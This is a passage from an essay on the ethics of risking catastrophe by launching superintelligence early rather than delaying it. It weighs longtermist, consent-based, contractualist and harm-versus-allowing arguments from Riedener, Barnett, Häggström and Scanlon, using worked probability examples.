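Authenticity is one such reason. Riedener imagines Leah, a Zen teacher who finds meditation tedious and does not really understand what she teaches. Her life seems false because she serves a value she does not appreciate. People a million years from now might enjoy performances of moving magnets, which they could sense directly, or kinds of friendship that nobody today can imagine. Working for their benefit is a little like Leah's teaching, because it would serve values that people today do not appreciate.

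Riedener's other reason is that helping distant people adds less meaning to one's life. In one example, Egan donates sperm and Djamila raises the child, Imani, who grows up to live very well. Imani's success adds more meaning to Djamila's life than to Egan's, because much of it reflects Djamila's care and character. Anyone who helps people in the far future is more like Egan, because countless other events will shape how those people live.

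The argument assumes that life in the far future will be very different from ours, and that a good life consists partly of things like friendship and achievement, whatever people feel about them. If pleasure were all that mattered, people today could care authentically about the pleasure of people in any century. Longtermists could also reply that the future might resemble the present. In Riedener's example, a one-in-a-billion chance of affecting 10^24 people amounts to affecting 10^15 people in expectation. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance that they would live much as we do would leave 100 billion. He doubts that even this chance is realistic, and says that people today would have little control over such lives anyway.

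Riedener gives only limited support to acceleration. He thinks people may often put their contemporaries first, however many future lives are at stake, because someone whose life was always governed by the far future would be alienated from everything they could appreciate. But a single decision to delay AI would not make anyone's whole life as false as Leah's. Riedener also thinks society should do much more for the far future than it does now, and that the United States should spend more on AI safety.

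Riedener's reasoning also creates a problem for people who want AI to give them very long lives. Most of the benefit in Bostrom's models comes from centuries of life after superintelligence. If that life is as strange as Riedener expects the far future to be, people today cannot fully appreciate its value either. But they could get used to it gradually, and the later years would belong to people who exist now.

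### Who may accept the risk

Someone who badly wants a longer life can volunteer for an experimental treatment. Launching superintelligence would enrol everybody else in the trial too.

A forum user conceded to Barnett that there was a case for taking some risk of extinction for the sake of people today, but called it careless to impose that risk on humanity because one person considered it acceptable. The user asked who gave AI companies the right to risk eight billion lives. Barnett replied that if morality is subjective, every moral decision depends on what somebody finds acceptable. He doubted that objective morality exists, and said that even if it did, he might still follow his own preferences if he found them more humane.

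The user then explained that the objection came from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they produce the best results. Barnett said he was not a deontologist and did not find the distinction between causing harm and allowing it very compelling. He described his ethics as a mix of personal attachments and broader utilitarian concerns, and said acceleration was acceptable only with adequate safety measures.

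Barnett explained where he thinks values come from, but the user had asked who gets to decide. A subjectivist can still believe that nobody should operate on an unwilling patient. If there are no moral facts, the case for consent may even be stronger, because nobody can claim to know a moral truth that entitles them to overrule everyone else.

The comparison with heart surgery raises the same question. Bostrom uses the comparison to ask whether superintelligence is a good bet for people who will otherwise die. Good odds are a reason to offer someone an operation, but surgeons normally still need the patient's consent. A surgeon who operates on a competent patient who has refused wrongs that patient, even if the patient lives for another 30 years.

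Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a bridge begins to lift. The driver asks whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse such a bad bet, so the case is a weak test of how much consent matters. For someone with 40 years left, a 1% chance of death shortens life by almost five months on average. A closer comparison would be a taxi taking all three passengers to hospital for treatment they need to survive. The jump might then be worth the risk, but the driver should still ask, and the passengers might disagree.

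In 2026, Häggström wrote that requiring everyone on Earth to consent would amount to a ban on superintelligence. He thought it reasonable to require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

It would be difficult for people to give informed consent to the risk from AI. A surgeon is supposed to tell the patient the odds, but estimates of the danger from AI run from one in ten million to near certainty. A majority also cannot consent for people who vote no, or for children too young to understand the question. Häggström is really proposing a democratic decision, which is how societies already settle many risks that people cannot avoid individually, such as those from power stations.

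People who die waiting for treatment have not consented to a delay either. Doctors can respect each patient's wishes separately, but superintelligence would have the same launch date for everyone. Requiring everybody's agreement would rule out any launch or any delay, depending on which one needed the agreement. An important difference is that voters who choose to wait can change their minds a year later, although some people will have died by then, whereas a failed launch would leave nobody alive to reverse the decision.

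### Justifying the risk to each person

Contractualism offers a way to judge risks that people cannot each accept or refuse for themselves. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Objections must rest on how a principle would affect individuals, so many people's small complaints do not add up to a large one. Since people who never exist cannot object, this approach mostly suits an argument about the living.

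Some contractualists compare people's prospects before anyone knows what will happen. Suppose delaying AI by one year would lower the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, and that AI could prevent every death and stop ageing if there were no catastrophe. The delay would raise the chance of survival by 0.8 percentage points for a 25-year-old man with a 0.2% chance of dying that year, but lower it by four points for a woman in her early eighties with a 5% chance of dying.

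The delay slightly raises the average person's chance of survival, because fewer than 1% of the world's people die in a normal year. But the woman has the strongest complaint, since she would lose five times as much from the delay as the young man would lose without it. If only the strongest complaint counts, AI should be launched without the delay. Contractualism can therefore favour acceleration even when a simple count of lives favours delay.

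The result changes if AI brings only ordinary cures. Suppose the woman would live ten more years if she survived, and the man would live 50 more. Four percentage points of her ten years is 0.4 years, and 0.8 points of his 50 years is also 0.4 years, so their complaints are equally strong. If the man were slightly younger, or the woman had less time left, his complaint would be stronger than hers, which would favour delay.

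Other contractualists focus on the deaths that will actually happen, even if nobody knows in advance who will die. Some people are certain to die during a delay, while launching at once might kill nobody, so this view also seems to favour an immediate launch. But the launch imposes a deadly risk on the young man mainly for other people's benefit, and many contractualists think that people have a stronger objection to being put in danger than to not being rescued from it. Whether this strengthens the young man's case depends on whether a delay would harm the old woman or merely fail to help her.

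### Whether a delay harms people or withholds a benefit

Barnett says that a pause would gravely harm billions of people. If someone prevented the development of a cure and he then died of cancer, he would consider himself harmed, whatever others called it. A critic on LessWrong objected to the word "harm". The critic argued that you can sue the factory whose pollution gave you cancer, but not the scientist who retired a year before they would have found the cure, or the agency that refused the scientist a grant. In the critic's view, the disease kills the patient, and people who slow down research only fail to prevent the death. The critic preferred to say that a delay has a "cost" in lives, and noted that Bostrom seems careful to use that word.

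Barnett answered that stopping an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head would harm the patient. He said a government harms patients in the same way when it forbids companies to speed up medical progress, whereas a scientist who retires merely declines to help. The critic agreed about the gunman but denied that patients have a right to discoveries nobody has made yet. Forcing a scientist to retire, the critic said, would harm the scientist but would not wrong every patient the scientist might have cured.

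This answer is hard to reconcile with what Barnett told the forum user about causing harm and allowing it. If that distinction is unimportant, it should not matter whether a government blocks research or declines to fund it, since the same patients die. If it is important, people who launch a dangerous AI also have to answer for causing harm. Barnett could say that the distinction affects only how much to blame people and not which policy is best, but then calling a delay a harm gives no reason against it beyond the number of deaths.

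This distinction could greatly change the one-point rule. Suppose killing someone is k times as bad as failing to save them, and a delay only fails to save people. The cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay is then k times smaller. The ten-year delay that Barnett rejects would prevent 80 million expected deaths from AI and, at the present death rate, allow about 600 million from other causes. It would be worthwhile if k were above 7.5.

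Most people think a surgeon must not kill one healthy person to provide organs for five patients, which suggests that k is above five when the killing is deliberate. But a failed launch would kill by accident, and people judge accidents less harshly. For example, they let ambulances speed through towns even though ambulances occasionally hit someone. And if a ban resembles holding a gun to a surgeon's head, a delay harms people too. In that case k is close to one, and the original rule applies again.

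Drug regulation is a closer comparison than a gunman. Regulators use the force of law to keep new drugs off the market until trials are complete, and some patients die waiting for drugs that would have saved them. Those deaths are a good reason to make trials faster, but few people say that the regulator killed the patients, because an untested drug might have done more harm than good. The case for holding back AI is stronger in one respect, because a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, while a failed launch would also kill people who had wanted to wait.
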